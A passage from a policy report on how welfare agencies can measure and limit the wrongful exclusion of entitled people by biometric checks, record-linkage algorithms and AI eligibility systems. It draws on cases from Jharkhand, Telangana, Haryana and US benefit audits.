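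Systems already in use have more time to comply. If an agency puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply from that date only if the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launches an eligibility model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires it to meet these duties.

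## Measuring how many entitled people are shut out

A system can have a sound legal basis and still stop many people who qualify for the benefit. An agency's own records rarely show how many. A refusal appears as a closed file, whether or not the applicant qualified. Someone who fails a fingerprint check and goes home looks the same in the data as someone who didn't need the benefit that month. Once the agency deletes a household from the rolls, every later count of how well the programme serves enrolled people also leaves that household out.

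Counts of failed fingerprint checks leave out people who were never listed as beneficiaries. India let people use their ration cards at any shop in the country, but only if they were on beneficiary lists from 2011 (The India Forum, 2025). A migrant family missing from those lists never reaches the fingerprint machine.

### Why savings are a misleading measure

Spending can fall because a new check cuts off entitled households, yet agencies often treat the fall as evidence that the check works. Suppose each household in the example programme receives 100 a month. At the strict setting described earlier, the check stops payments to 28,500 households that aren't entitled and 58,200 that are. Spending falls by 8.67 million a month, of which only 2.85 million comes from ending wrong payments. The other 5.82 million is money the agency owes to entitled households, and the accounts don't separate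 the two amounts.

The United States is tying state funding of SNAP, its food-aid programme for people on low incomes, to a payment error rate that leaves out people wrongly refused. The rate counts only overpayments and underpayments, so a state that refused every applicant would have a rate of zero, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out. USDA (2026), the agriculture department, put the national rate at 10.62 percent for the 2025 financial year. From 1 October 2027, according to News From The States, states will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs depending on their rate. They won't be charged for wrongful refusals, and in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses that had rewarded states for low error rates in refusals.

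FRAC reports that Arizona's caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026, and blames wrongful refusals and new obstacles. It may be right, but the same federal law also expanded work requirements, so some of the people who lost benefits may no longer have qualified. Neither a falling caseload nor falling spending shows which explanation is correct.

### What to measure, and whom to ask

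An agency needs to start measuring before launch, because any existing system already fails some entitled people, and without a baseline the agency can't tell which failures are new. It should also find out who lacks what the new check will require, such as a linked identity number or a phone, and how many trips people make to claim, how long claiming takes and how much they spend on fares. Areas that start a few months later than others can serve as a comparison group.

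After launch, the agency should ask the same questions again and compare the answers with its own payment records. It also has to reach people who received nothing, which depends on where it draws its samples.

| Group | What the agency's records contain | Where to draw the sample |
|---|---|---|
| People who were paid | A payment or transaction | The rolls, checked against what people say they received |
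| People on the rolls who collected nothing | No transaction | The rolls, not the list of payments |
| Refused applicants | A closed file | All refusals, including those for missed interviews |
| People removed from the rolls | Often nothing | A dated copy of the rolls from before the removals |
| People who gave up or never applied | An unfinished form, or nothing | A survey of the general population |

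An agency can keep measuring exclusion cheaply by regularly phoning a random sample of people. But in October 2017, rural areas of Jharkhand, India, had only 40 phone connections per 100 people. In a place like that, the agency would also need to visit homes, because people without phones may be the most likely to fail a digital check.

### The experiment in Jharkhand

The most detailed evidence on exclusion comes from a study of food rations in Jharkhand. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied what happened when the state began to require fingerprint checks. The checks involved no learned model, so the evidence concerns infrastructure alone. The detailed figures below come from the September 2021 revision of the working paper, which first appeared in 2020.

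Rations are India's largest welfare programme. Each member of an eligible household may buy 5 kilograms of grain a month at a discount of 80 to 90 percent. The licensed dealers who sell the grain can profit by diverting it to the open market. Before the reform, a household member showed a paper card and the dealer filled in a ledger that officials rarely checked.

Under the new system, a household had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card, and whoever collected the grain had to scan a finger on the dealer's machine. After three failed scans, the person could ask for a one-time code by phone. But a household with no linked number could not use the machine, and the state provided no manual override.

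The state agreed to introduce the machines in random order across 132 sub-districts. It started with 87 sub-districts in August 2016 and added the other 45 in April and May 2017. Because the order was random, the researchers could attribute differences between the two groups in early 2017 to the fingerprint checks. They drew a panel of 3,840 households from the government's list of beneficiaries and surveyed them once before the change and three times after it. They compared the households' answers with official records of the grain sent to each shop. The sample represents 15.1 million people.

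In the areas still without machines, the state sent goods worth 579 rupees a month per ration card, and households received 463 rupees' worth, a leakage of 20 percent. Most of the leakage came from the 15 percent of households that received nothing in a given month. At most 3 percent of the cards were fake, and among households that never collected, only 1 percent said they hadn't needed the food. Researchers who surveyed people only after launch might have blamed the fingerprint checks for exclusion that already existed.

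On average, the checks made little difference to the value that households received, which fell by about 1 rupee a month, with a margin of error of 24 rupees either way. Government spending rose by about 2 percent and leakage did not fall. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from an average of 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month, and the cost of collecting rations rose from 41 rupees to 48.

A minority of households suffered a serious loss that these small averages obscure. The share of households receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the reform, the share rose by 10 points, from about 15 to 25 percent, and this result is much firmer. This group accounts for 2.3 points of the overall increase (10 points × 23 percent), or nearly all of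 it.

The unlinked households were poorer and less educated than the rest. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations because of the checks, even though the state had linked more than 90 percent of cards by October 2016. The effects were no worse where the mobile signal was weak, although many people had expected poor coverage to be the main problem.

### The cut in grain supplies

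The second phase, called reconciliation, began statewide in July 2017. Until then, the state had sent each shop enough grain for all its registered households, regardless of how much the dealer had handed out the month before. Under reconciliation, it subtracted the grain the dealer should still have had in stock. If a shop needed 100 kilograms and its electronic records implied that 30 were left over, the state sent 70.

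The state counted leftover grain from the day each shop got its machine. Dealers in the early areas therefore had to account for eleven months of stock, an average of 7,715 kilograms, compared with two months and 3,346 kilograms in the late areas. Many had probably sold the grain already. They received smaller deliveries and passed part of the shortage on to their customers.

| Effect of reconciliation | Early areas | Late areas |
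|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of grain sent, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that fall that was less leakage | 66% | 78% |
| Part that was less food for households | 34% | 22% |
| Average fall over four months | 17% | 9% |
| Part of that fall that was less leakage | 51% | 66% |
| Part that was less food for households | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of households receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

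Officials often cited the lower deliveries as evidence of reduced leakage. The household surveys showed that between a fifth and a half of the reduction was food that people no longer received. Leakage can also fall without any drop in spending. In Andhra Pradesh, smartcards cut leakage sharply, but spending stayed the same because the money went to the intended recipients instead.

The machines' records were also unreliable. A dealer's next delivery now depended on how much grain he had recorded as sold, so both he and his customers had a reason to overstate his sales. Households reported receiving less grain than they had confirmed with their fingerprints. An agency that checked only its biometric records would have counted that missing grain as delivered.

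In the first month, an estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million additional people received nothing. Where the figure falls in that range depends on whether districts outside the experiment resembled the early or the late areas. Dealers and beneficiaries objected, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months. Including those excluded by the fingerprint checks, 1.5 to 2 million people lost their benefits at some point.

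Muralidharan and colleagues think better management of the transition could have prevented most of this harm. The random rollout had left some shops with much larger recorded stocks than others, so they could estimate how the effect of reconciliation varied with those stocks and project it to a shop that started at zero. They estimate that with this "clean slate", leakage would have fallen by 13.4 percent of the value the state sent, or 77 percent of all leakage, without reducing what households received. The projection assumes that having machines earlier affected later results only through the recorded stocks.

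### The dispute over what the study shows

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, three economists who had studied the same ration system, objected to this reading on the website Ideas for India in September 2020. They agreed with the findings on fingerprint checks. Based on their own survey of 890 households in June 2017, they had called the checks "pain without gain". But they thought the study's public summaries gave the false impression that an experiment had shown a fall in leakage.

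During reconciliation, the state sent less grain, and some dealers made up part of the shortage from stock they had kept back, so the gap between grain sent and grain received narrowed. Their main argument was that this was a temporary recovery of past leakage, and that most of the effect faded within three months. They called the clean-slate estimate "very speculative" and argued that simpler smartcards could supply the records that reconciliation needs.

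They also saw a danger that might outlast the transition. Before reconciliation, a dealer lost nothing by giving rice to a widow whose fingerprints never worked. Afterwards, the state would count any grain he handed over without a scan as still in his stock and deduct it from his next delivery, so a rule intended to stop theft would penalise him for helping her.

In their reply, Muralidharan and colleagues conceded that they should have told the public which results came from the experiment, but they defended the finding itself. Deliveries of rice and wheat fell abruptly in July 2017, and the fall was larger where recorded stocks were larger. There was no such fall for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. Even before July, dealers in the early areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to drop by 72 percent, which suggests that they expected to have less grain to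 divert. Only about a third of the dealers answered that question. Muralidharan and colleagues gave more weight to the first month's figures because the state later granted many exemptions.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) replied that their main concern was the lack of evidence of a sustained fall in leakage, not the lack of an experiment. The policy had collapsed too soon to provide that evidence.

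The comparison with sugar, salt and kerosene is good evidence that reconciliation caused the changes in July, but it can't show what would have happened in an ordinary month once dealers had used up or accounted for their old stocks. The state reintroduced the policy in August 2018, after the study's surveys ended. Both sides accept that the reforms excluded many people, so an agency can rely on that finding more than on the projected savings.

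### The cancelled ration cards

The state also deleted 144,161 ration cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. This was 6 percent of the total, three times the proportion deleted in the previous two years. According to Drèze and colleagues, the government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements.

The Wire reports that the state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample. Only 26 of the 213 were fake, and the other 187 (88 percent) belonged to real households. If the 213 are treated as a simple random sample, the margin of error on that percentage is about 4 points. The Wire's report treats all the real households as entitled, although some may not have been. Drèze and colleagues think that few were ineligible, since most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

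The state deleted 36 percent of cards with no linked Aadhaar number, but only 2 percent of the others. Unlinked cards were more likely to be fake, but there were so few fake cards on the rolls that most unlinked cards still belonged to real people. An agency using a learned model would make the same mistake if it treated a high risk score for those cards as proof of fraud.

Drèze and colleagues write that the state did not tell cardholders it had cancelled their cards, and had still not published the list of cancelled cards in 2020. One of the cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled it because it was not linked to Aadhaar. The government attributed her death to malaria, while activists and neighbours said she had been asking for rice the family did not have.

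A survey of current cardholders would have missed all these families. The researchers found them because they drew their sample from an older list.

### Auditing refusals

The United States has checked random samples of refused unemployment claims since 2001. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes how each state samples its refusals every week, for a total of 150 a year for each of three types: too little past income, the reason for leaving the last job, and other conditions such as being available for work. Investigators then gather the facts again and decide whether each refusal was right. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing that year's samples, so the audit is still in use.

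*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that audits found between 9 and 19 percent of refusals over the past ten years were wrong. In 2023, 11.26 percent of refusals based on income were wrong nationally, compared with 25.58 percent in California and 34.81 percent in Georgia. This evidence mostly concerns decisions by staff and conventional software, but an agency could audit an AI system's refusals in the same way, because investigators check the claimant's circumstances and don't need to know how the system works.

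An audit can also help locate the cause of wrongful refusals. In Georgia, wrong wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors in income-based refusals. Nationally, when states reconsidered a claimant's income without looking at an alternative period of earnings, 56 percent of the refusals were wrong. These cases made up only 7 percent of income-based refusals but over a third of the wrongful ones. An agency that finds such a pattern can correct one procedure instead of loosening every check.

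SNAP's audit of refusals, terminations and suspensions found errors in 44.5 percent of cases nationally in 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. That rate includes procedural errors such as late decisions and unclear letters. The decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of cases. The rate is also a share of the refusals, terminations and suspensions, not of eligible people. FRAC therefore misreads it when it concludes that 14 states wrongly refused or cut off more than half of their eligible applicants and participants.

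SNAP's audit also misses some wrongful exclusion. As FRAC explains, if an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records that the applicant failed to complete it, and the audit counts the denial as correct. An agency should check whether such applicants had a fair chance to comply.

Suppose the agency in the example programme refuses 50,000 claims in a year, mostly from new applicants. It chooses 1,000 refusals at random and has independent investigators establish the facts again. They find that 120 of the refusals, or 12 percent, were wrong. At that rate, the agency wrongly refused about 6,000 people that year.

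The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000), or about 2 percentage points, so the agency has wrongly refused about 6,000 people, give or take 1,000. A sample of 250 would double the margin. A specimen report for states from the U.S. Department of Labor gives an error rate of 11.55 percent from 128 cases, with a margin of almost 6 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a serious problem, but not to tell whether it became slightly better or worse in a year.

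Missing cases can add more uncertainty than a small sample does. If the investigators can establish the facts for only 800 of the 1,000 people, and 96 of those refusals are wrong, the measured rate is still 12 percent. But the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 9.6 percent, if all the other refusals were right, to 29.6 percent, if they were all wrong. That range corresponds to between 4,800 and 14,800 people. The American audit has this weakness. In its 2024 report, investigators had not interviewed the claimant in 56 percent of the income-based refusals they sampled, compared with 19 percent of payments. The agency would probably learn more by trying harder to find the missing 200 people than by adding 200 who are easy to reach.

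The 12 percent is the share of refusals that were wrong, not the share of entitled applicants whom the agency refused. If the agency also approved 145,000 entitled applicants, it wrongly refused 6,000 out of 151,000, or about 4 percent. It should publish both figures, because a surge of applications from people who clearly don't qualify would lower the 12 percent even if the agency wrongly refused just as many entitled people.

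The audit also helps engineers train a model. If engineers label all 50,000 refusals as correct, they teach the model to repeat about 6,000 mistakes. The 1,000 audited cases have more reliable labels, and engineers can set some of them aside to test the model.

### Choosing how much exclusion to tolerate

Some agencies already set different limits for the two kinds of error. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of no more than 6 percent for payment errors and 1 percent for errors in refusals and terminations. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a table from North Carolina's health department, lists New Mexico's 2024 rate of errors in refusals and terminations as 53.56 percent, including procedural errors.

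A more useful limit is based on the harm each error does. Let *r* be the number of wrong payments that together do as much harm as wrongly stopping one entitled household. The total harm is the number of wrong payments plus *r* times the number of entitled households stopped. The table shows this total for the three settings from the example programme and for having no check.

| Setting | Harm if *r* = 1 | Harm if *r* = 2 | Harm if *r* = 5 |
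|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Lenient | 19,850 | 24,700 | 39,250 |
| Middle | 25,400 | 44,800 | 103,000 |
| Strict | 59,700 | 117,900 | 292,500 |

The strict setting is the worst in every column. The lenient one is best if a wrongful stop does as much harm as one or two wrong payments, but if it does as much harm as five, the agency would do better without the check. The table leaves out the false claims that the check deters, which is an argument for keeping it, and the cost of running it, which is an argument against.

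Choosing *r* is a political judgment, and ministers should make it openly. A wrong payment costs the public the amount of the benefit, while a wrongful stop costs the household that amount and may also lead to debt, eviction or hunger. If the agency corrects wrongful stops within days and pays what it owes, *r* might be close to 1. If a family goes without food for several months, *r* should be much higher.

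Once *r* is fixed, the agency can calculate how many entitled households a check may stop. A check that prevents 15,000 wrong payments is worth having only if it stops fewer than 15,000/*r* entitled households. With *r* at 5, the limit is 3,000 households, or about 0.3 percent of the 970,000 that are entitled. The lenient setting stops 4,850, which is over the limit. If the agency added a fallback that paid 2,000 of those households at once, the number would fall to 2,850, which is under it.

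The agency can use an audit to test whether the check stays within this limit. The lenient setting stops 19,850 households. Auditing a random sample of 1,000 of them would put the number of entitled households at about 4,850, give or take 530, which is precise enough to show that the check exceeds the limit. The audit would miss people who gave up before the agency made a decision, so the household survey is still necessary.

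An overall limit can still hide severe harm to a small group. In Jharkhand, the share of households receiving nothing rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, so a limit of 3 points would have allowed the fingerprint checks to continue. But among households without a linked number, the increase was 10 points. The agency should therefore apply the limit separately to each group it expects to have trouble with the check, and take larger samples from small groups so that it can measure the increase in each one.

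## Testing linked records before they cancel anyone's benefit

Jharkhand cancelled many ration cards because they had no identity number attached. Two other Indian states, Telangana and Haryana, stopped benefits because software linked a record, such as a car registration or a death, to the wrong person. An agency can catch many of these errors before launch by checking matches against the facts without stopping anyone's payment.

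### How software links two records

Suppose the example programme excludes households that own a car. The vehicle register and the benefit rolls share no identity number, so the software has to match people by name, address and whatever else both contain. It can't rely on exact matches, because one person's name may be spelled in different ways. Amnesty International, which examined the technique, gives the example of a name written as both "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna", which exact matching would treat as two people.

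The software first cleans the entries by putting dates into one format, expanding abbreviations and reducing variant spellings to a common form. This helps where clerks transliterate names from several languages in different ways. But cleaning can also remove real differences. If the software drops middle names, it may treat two cousins as the same person.

The software then chooses which pairs of records to compare. Checking a million households against two million vehicles would take two trillion comparisons, so it sorts the records into blocks, perhaps by district, and compares only records in the same block. With 500 equal blocks, the number falls to four billion. If a family has moved but the rolls still show the old address, the software compares them with strangers in their old district and never with their own records in the new one.

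The software gives each pair of records a similarity score. A match on a rare name should raise the score more than a match on a common one, and a match on date of birth can matter more than either. In a district where 20,000 men own cars and one man in 500 has a particular name, about 40 car owners will share that name. If the register holds full dates of birth, a claimant with that name will almost never match a stranger on both name and date. If it holds only the year of birth, and the owners' ages are spread evenly over 50 years, he has a better than even chance of matching at least one stranger.

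Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the software treats two records as belonging to the same person. A lower threshold finds more undeclared cars but also links more strangers. The software then merges the matching records into one profile, which can spread a mistake. If a widow's record matches her late husband's because they shared an address and a phone, and his matches a namesake's, the namesake's car may be listed on her profile.

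Finally, the software applies the eligibility rules to the profile. A rule about households counts everyone at the address, so a woman can lose her benefit because her nephew registered his car at her flat. Even a correct link can give the wrong answer if the owner sold the car years ago and nobody updated the register.

### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Posidex Technologies developed Samagra Vedika, Telangana's system for linking records. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) traces it to a 2016 project for the Hyderabad police. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

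The system draws on as many as 30 databases. Amnesty International lists pension, land, electricity, water, ration card and vehicle records among the sources, and says the state has access to more than 380 million records. All the databases held names and addresses, but only some held a date of birth or a father's name.

Aadhaar numbers could have removed some of the guesswork, but the state presented its system's ability to work without them as an advantage. HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020) describes an October 2018 email in which Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, offered the system to the national government. Three weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had limited the use of Aadhaar to protect privacy, which made a less certain way of identifying people more attractive. Ranjan wrote of an "immediate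 need" for methods that didn't depend on Aadhaar.

To hold a ration card in Telangana, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It may not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. If Samagra Vedika matches a claimant closely enough to a record that would break one of these conditions, it tags the claimant as ineligible. Officials can overrule the tag only by giving reasons and evidence.

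Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. Officials held her renewal application for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because her family supposedly owned a car. The software had matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a Syed Hyder Ali. A local charity, ASEEM, helped her trace the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then said her family's income was too high. The Pulitzer Center's reporters found that this was also untrue.

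The state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Linkage can't explain all of these, because the count begins two years before the system existed. Deccan Herald reported that the state considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card, and the published totals don't separate wrong matches from other grounds.

### What the field checks found

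S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations. Telangana's High Court dismissed his case, but on 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, about 1.9 million in all. The state's chief secretary also had to explain on oath what field checks, if any, officials had made before the cancellations. When the state's lawyer said the cancellations were part of a national exercise, the court gave the reply that Chowdhury (2022) used as a headline, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*.

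In Hyderabad alone, officials planned to re-verify 163,000 cards within 15 days, according to The Siasat Daily. That is nearly 11,000 a day. At eight home visits per official per day, the city would have needed almost 1,400 officials, so the plan probably didn't allow for a visit to every home.

People across the state submitted 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. This doesn't support the Pulitzer Center reporters' suggestion that at least 7.5 percent of the cancelled cards were wrongly cancelled, because about 1.4 million cancelled cards had led to no application. Their holders may have died, moved, known that they didn't qualify, or never heard about the checks. Some families' circumstances had also changed since they lost their cards.

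The approvals alone amount to 0.8 percent of the 1.9 million cards. If the same approval rate held for the pending applications, about 37,000 households would regain their rations. Visiting a few thousand randomly chosen people whose cards had been cancelled would have given a better estimate of the error rate than half a million applications did.

### The government's defence

Ranjan defended Samagra Vedika to the Pulitzer Center's reporters by saying that the in-person verification it replaced had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. He said departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". The state has also said that the system attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases. It says it has corrected most of those errors. Neither the government nor Posidex had published data that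 would let anyone check these figures.

In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said the system filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before. He also said the investigation had highlighted only one genuine applicant who was excluded, but the reporters had confirmed three such cases, and the state had approved 15,471 applications after the court's order.

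### Why a 95 percent catch rate is not enough

The 95 percent figure is the share of unentitled people the match catches. An agency also needs to know how often the match wrongly flags people who are entitled. Suppose a match in the example programme catches 95 percent of the 30,000 households that aren't entitled, or 28,500, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 970,000 that are entitled, or 19,400. About 40 percent of its 47,900 flags would be wrong.

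The agency could still truthfully call this match 97.9 percent accurate, because it classifies 979,100 of the million households correctly. Most of those are entitled households that it leaves alone.

If a share *p* of households isn't entitled to the benefit, and the match correctly flags a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]. The table keeps *p* at 3 percent and *c* at 95 percent.

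| Entitled households wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 29,470 | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 4,850 | 33,350 | 14.5% |
| 2% | 19,400 | 47,900 | 40.5% |
| 5% | 48,500 | 77,000 | 63.0% |

The share of flags that are wrong also rises as the agency removes households that aren't entitled. Once it has removed the 28,500 it correctly caught, only 1,500 remain. If it runs the same match the next year, before any new ones have joined, it will produce 1,425 correct flags and 19,400 wrong ones, even if it catches 95 percent of the 1,500. That means 93 percent of flags will be wrong. A threshold that was tolerable for the first match may be far too low for routine use.

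### Haryana's Family ID

A shared identity number doesn't prevent these errors by itself. Haryana, a state in northern India, uses Aadhaar to link records for its Family ID (Parivar Pehchan Patra). Each family gets an eight-digit number and a profile covering births, deaths, jobs, property and income. The state launched the Family ID in July 2019 and made it compulsory for all welfare benefits a year later. The government argued that it could then deliver benefits without asking people for documents or sending someone to check.

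Over three years, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows because its records listed them as dead, according to Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). Many of them had presumably died, but several thousand had not. Dhuli Chand, who was 102, lost his pension this way, and his family went to the district offices at least ten times. In September 2022 he rode to meet officials in a mock wedding procession, with a placard saying he was alive. The state restored his pension after he also met a local politician.

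In August 2023 the chief minister gave figures for 63,353 old-age pensions that the state had halted because of Family ID data. Officials later found that 44,050 of the recipients, or 70 percent, were eligible. This is stronger evidence than Telangana's 7.5 percent because it covers everyone in the group, not just those who applied. But the group must exclude most of the recorded deaths, since there were far more than 63,353 of them.

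It isn't clear how many of the errors AI caused. After electronic checks and field visits had both failed, Haryana estimated some incomes with what it called "logic-based artificial intelligence". It wouldn't say whether the errors came from wrong predictions or wrong data entry. Some of them could have been detected without advanced technology. Daya Kor, for example, lost her widow's pension because the records listed incomes of 600,000 rupees each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter.

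Correcting one record wasn't always enough. Ram Chander and his wife were both wrongly listed as dead. Their status in the Family ID was changed to "Alive" in July 2022, but another government database still listed them as dead. Their pensions resumed about six months after they stopped. Similar errors have continued since then. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* describes a 73-year-old man who learned in July 2025 that the system listed both him and his wife as dead, although only she had died.

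### Telangana's unified card

Telangana now plans to link still more records. Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a card covering each resident's benefits across government departments. The plan includes collecting data on every resident and using AI to keep each profile up to date. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana*, his reasons are that AI analysis would make welfare more transparent, direct benefits more accurately to the intended recipients, and help identify ineligible people.

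In August the state's High Court also expressed concern about ineligible recipients and what they cost the government, according to The Siasat Daily's *So many free schemes* (2026).

ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the chief minister in July to suspend the plan. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports their argument that only the legislature can authorise such a profile. The groups want the state to audit Samagra Vedika and publish the results, carry out the Supreme Court's order on field checks, and guarantee human review before it denies anyone a benefit.

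One planned use would send death certificates automatically to the pensions database so that the state can stop paying pensioners who have died. That aim is reasonable. But if the software matches a certificate to the surviving husband or wife and nobody contacts the household first, the state will repeat Haryana's mistake of cancelling a living person's pension.

Telangana began distributing more than 561,000 new ration cards in July 2025, according to South First (2025). The Siasat Daily's *Uttam reviews arrangements for smart ration card lunch on Aug 15* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the state had 10.6 million cards covering 34.3 million people. These totals don't show how many families who wrongly lost a card have since regained one.

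### Tests to run before launch

The agency should first run the match on the full rolls without acting on the results. It can then have investigators check a random sample of 1,000 of the 47,900 flags without seeing the scores. For each flag, they need to find out whether the two records belong to the same person, whether the information is still true, and whether it breaks the eligibility rule. Records from different people point to a problem with the matching method or the threshold, outdated information to a problem with the source, and information that doesn't affect eligibility to a problem with the rule. A sample of 1,000 would put the share of wrong flags at about 40 percent, give or take 3 points.

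The agency would learn little about the cases the match misses from a random sample of unflagged households. Only 1,500 of the 952,100 unflagged households aren't entitled, so a sample of 1,000 would probably include just one or two of them. The agency can learn more by testing the match on records it has already linked by hand, such as those of its own staff who own cars, and on invented records with misspelt names and old addresses.

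Amnesty International planned to test Posidex's general matching product with invented records, but gave up after a year, partly because access cost too much. The state had also refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code, saying the company had rights over it. Before signing a contract, an agency should therefore secure the right to run such tests and to let outsiders run them.

As in Jharkhand, the average can hide much greater harm to some people. Suppose 50,000 of the entitled households have very common names, and the match wrongly flags 10 percent of them, or 5,000. If it wrongly flags just under 1.6 percent of the other 920,000, the average is still 2 percent, but about 5 percent of entitled households receive about a quarter of the wrong flags. The agency should measure the rate separately for people with common names, speakers of each major language, women who changed their name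 on marriage, widows, and people who have moved. It can choose some of these groups by looking at how its registers record names.

The agency also needs to know how old each source is. Samagra Vedika grew out of a household survey that Telangana carried out in August 2014, and any address from that survey was seven years old when officials rejected Bismillah Bee's application. To test a vehicle register, the agency could trace a few hundred entries and count how many cars still belong to the listed owner. It should also correct a test record at its source, check whether the correction reaches every copy, and check again after the next update in case the old entry has returned.

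The most important safeguard is that a match starts an inquiry instead of ending a payment. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told parliament that it advised all states to verify ration cards properly, including in the field. But a written requirement isn't enough. Telangana still required physical checks under Samagra Vedika, yet Bismillah Bee said nobody visited her, and officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective they simply rejected anyone the algorithm identified as rich. The payment system should therefore block any cancellation unless there is a signed record of an inquiry and the household has been notified.

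### The cost of checking, and the risk of corruption

Field checks can cost less than the wrong payments they stop. Suppose a visit in the example programme costs 50 and a household's monthly benefit is 100. Visiting all 47,900 flagged households would cost about 2.4 million. Ending the 28,500 wrong payments would save 2.85 million a month, so the savings would cover the cost of the visits within the first month. 150 inspectors, each making eight visits a day, could finish in about 40 working days.

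The larger cost is the wrong payments that continue during the inquiry. They would total 5.7 million over two months, although the agency might recover some of it. Stopping all flagged payments before the inquiry would instead withhold 3.88 million from entitled households. On the measure of harm introduced earlier, paying during the inquiry is the better choice if stopping an entitled household's payment does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as making a wrong payment.

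Many flags don't need a visit. Bismillah Bee's case depended on one registration number, which an official could have looked up in the vehicle register. The agency could start with desk checks and phone calls, and send inspectors only to households whose cases remain unresolved.

Sending inspectors also brings back the discretion Telangana wanted to remove. An official who decides whether a family looks poor can ask for a bribe, but he can't invent a car registration. This is a serious argument for linkage, and even Masood doesn't oppose comparing records. In a petition to the state's civil supplies minister, he asked that officials check the ration rolls against Aadhaar, the census and electoral data, and called for manual verification and notice to anyone they reject.

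Telangana's defence would be more convincing if the state had measured how often its officials wrongly refused people before Samagra Vedika. An agency can measure its own rate by auditing refusals before launch. To make bribery harder, the agency can assign inspectors to households at random, require them to record the evidence behind each finding, and send a second inspector to one household in 20. The second inspections would add about 2,400 visits in the example programme.

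## Checking identity with a way through when the check fails

A claimant with correct records still has to prove that they are hers. Many governments check this with biometrics, which are body measurements such as fingerprints or face scans. Since July 2025, India has required face recognition for food rations meant for pregnant women, new mothers and small children, which provides direct evidence of what happens when a government adds AI to a national ID.

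### How a biometric check works

At enrolment, a camera or scanner captures an image of the person's face or finger, and software reduces it to a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. In face recognition, a learned model produces the templates. When the person later makes a claim, a device captures a live image and may prompt her to blink, to check that nobody is holding up a photograph. The software turns the live image into a second template, scores how similar the two templates are, and accepts her if the score is above a threshold.

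An identity check can turn away the right person (a false rejection) or let someone else through (a false acceptance). Raising the threshold for a match increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances, so a supplier can make either rate look good by moving the threshold. An agency should therefore ask for both rates at the same threshold, measured on people like its own claimants.

Suppose the example programme handles a million checks a month, and impostors make 2,000 of the attempts. The error rates below are invented.

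| Threshold | False rejection rate | Genuine claimants rejected | False acceptance rate | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4% | 39,920 | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |
| Medium | 2% | 19,960 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Low | 0.5% | 4,990 | 1% | 20 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one spares about 35,000 genuine claimants a month and lets in about 20 more impostors. The number of additional impostors may be higher in practice, because suppliers usually measure false acceptance on strangers, and a claimant's sister looks more like her than a stranger does. But even ten times as many would mean 200 additional wrong payments a month.

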